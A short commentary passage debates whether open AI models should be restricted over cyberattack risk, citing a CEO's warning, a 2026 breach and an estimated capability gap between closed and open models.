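Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned that open models could lead to widespread and devastating cyberattacks, and said governments may need to restrict their distribution. Anthropic sells closed models, so it would gain commercially from such limits. Others argue that open models help defenders more than attackers, and point out that Hugging Face needed one after the July 2026 breach, though that case can't show which group benefits more overall.

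The protection bans offer depends partly on the gap between closed and open models, which AISI estimated at four to seven months in summer 2026. During that time, an operator who wants the most capable model must either use a provider that can detect the attack or steal access. The gap matters most for attacks that only the newest models can carry out. It offers little protection to a poorly defended shop, because an older, downloadable model may already be good enough to break in.
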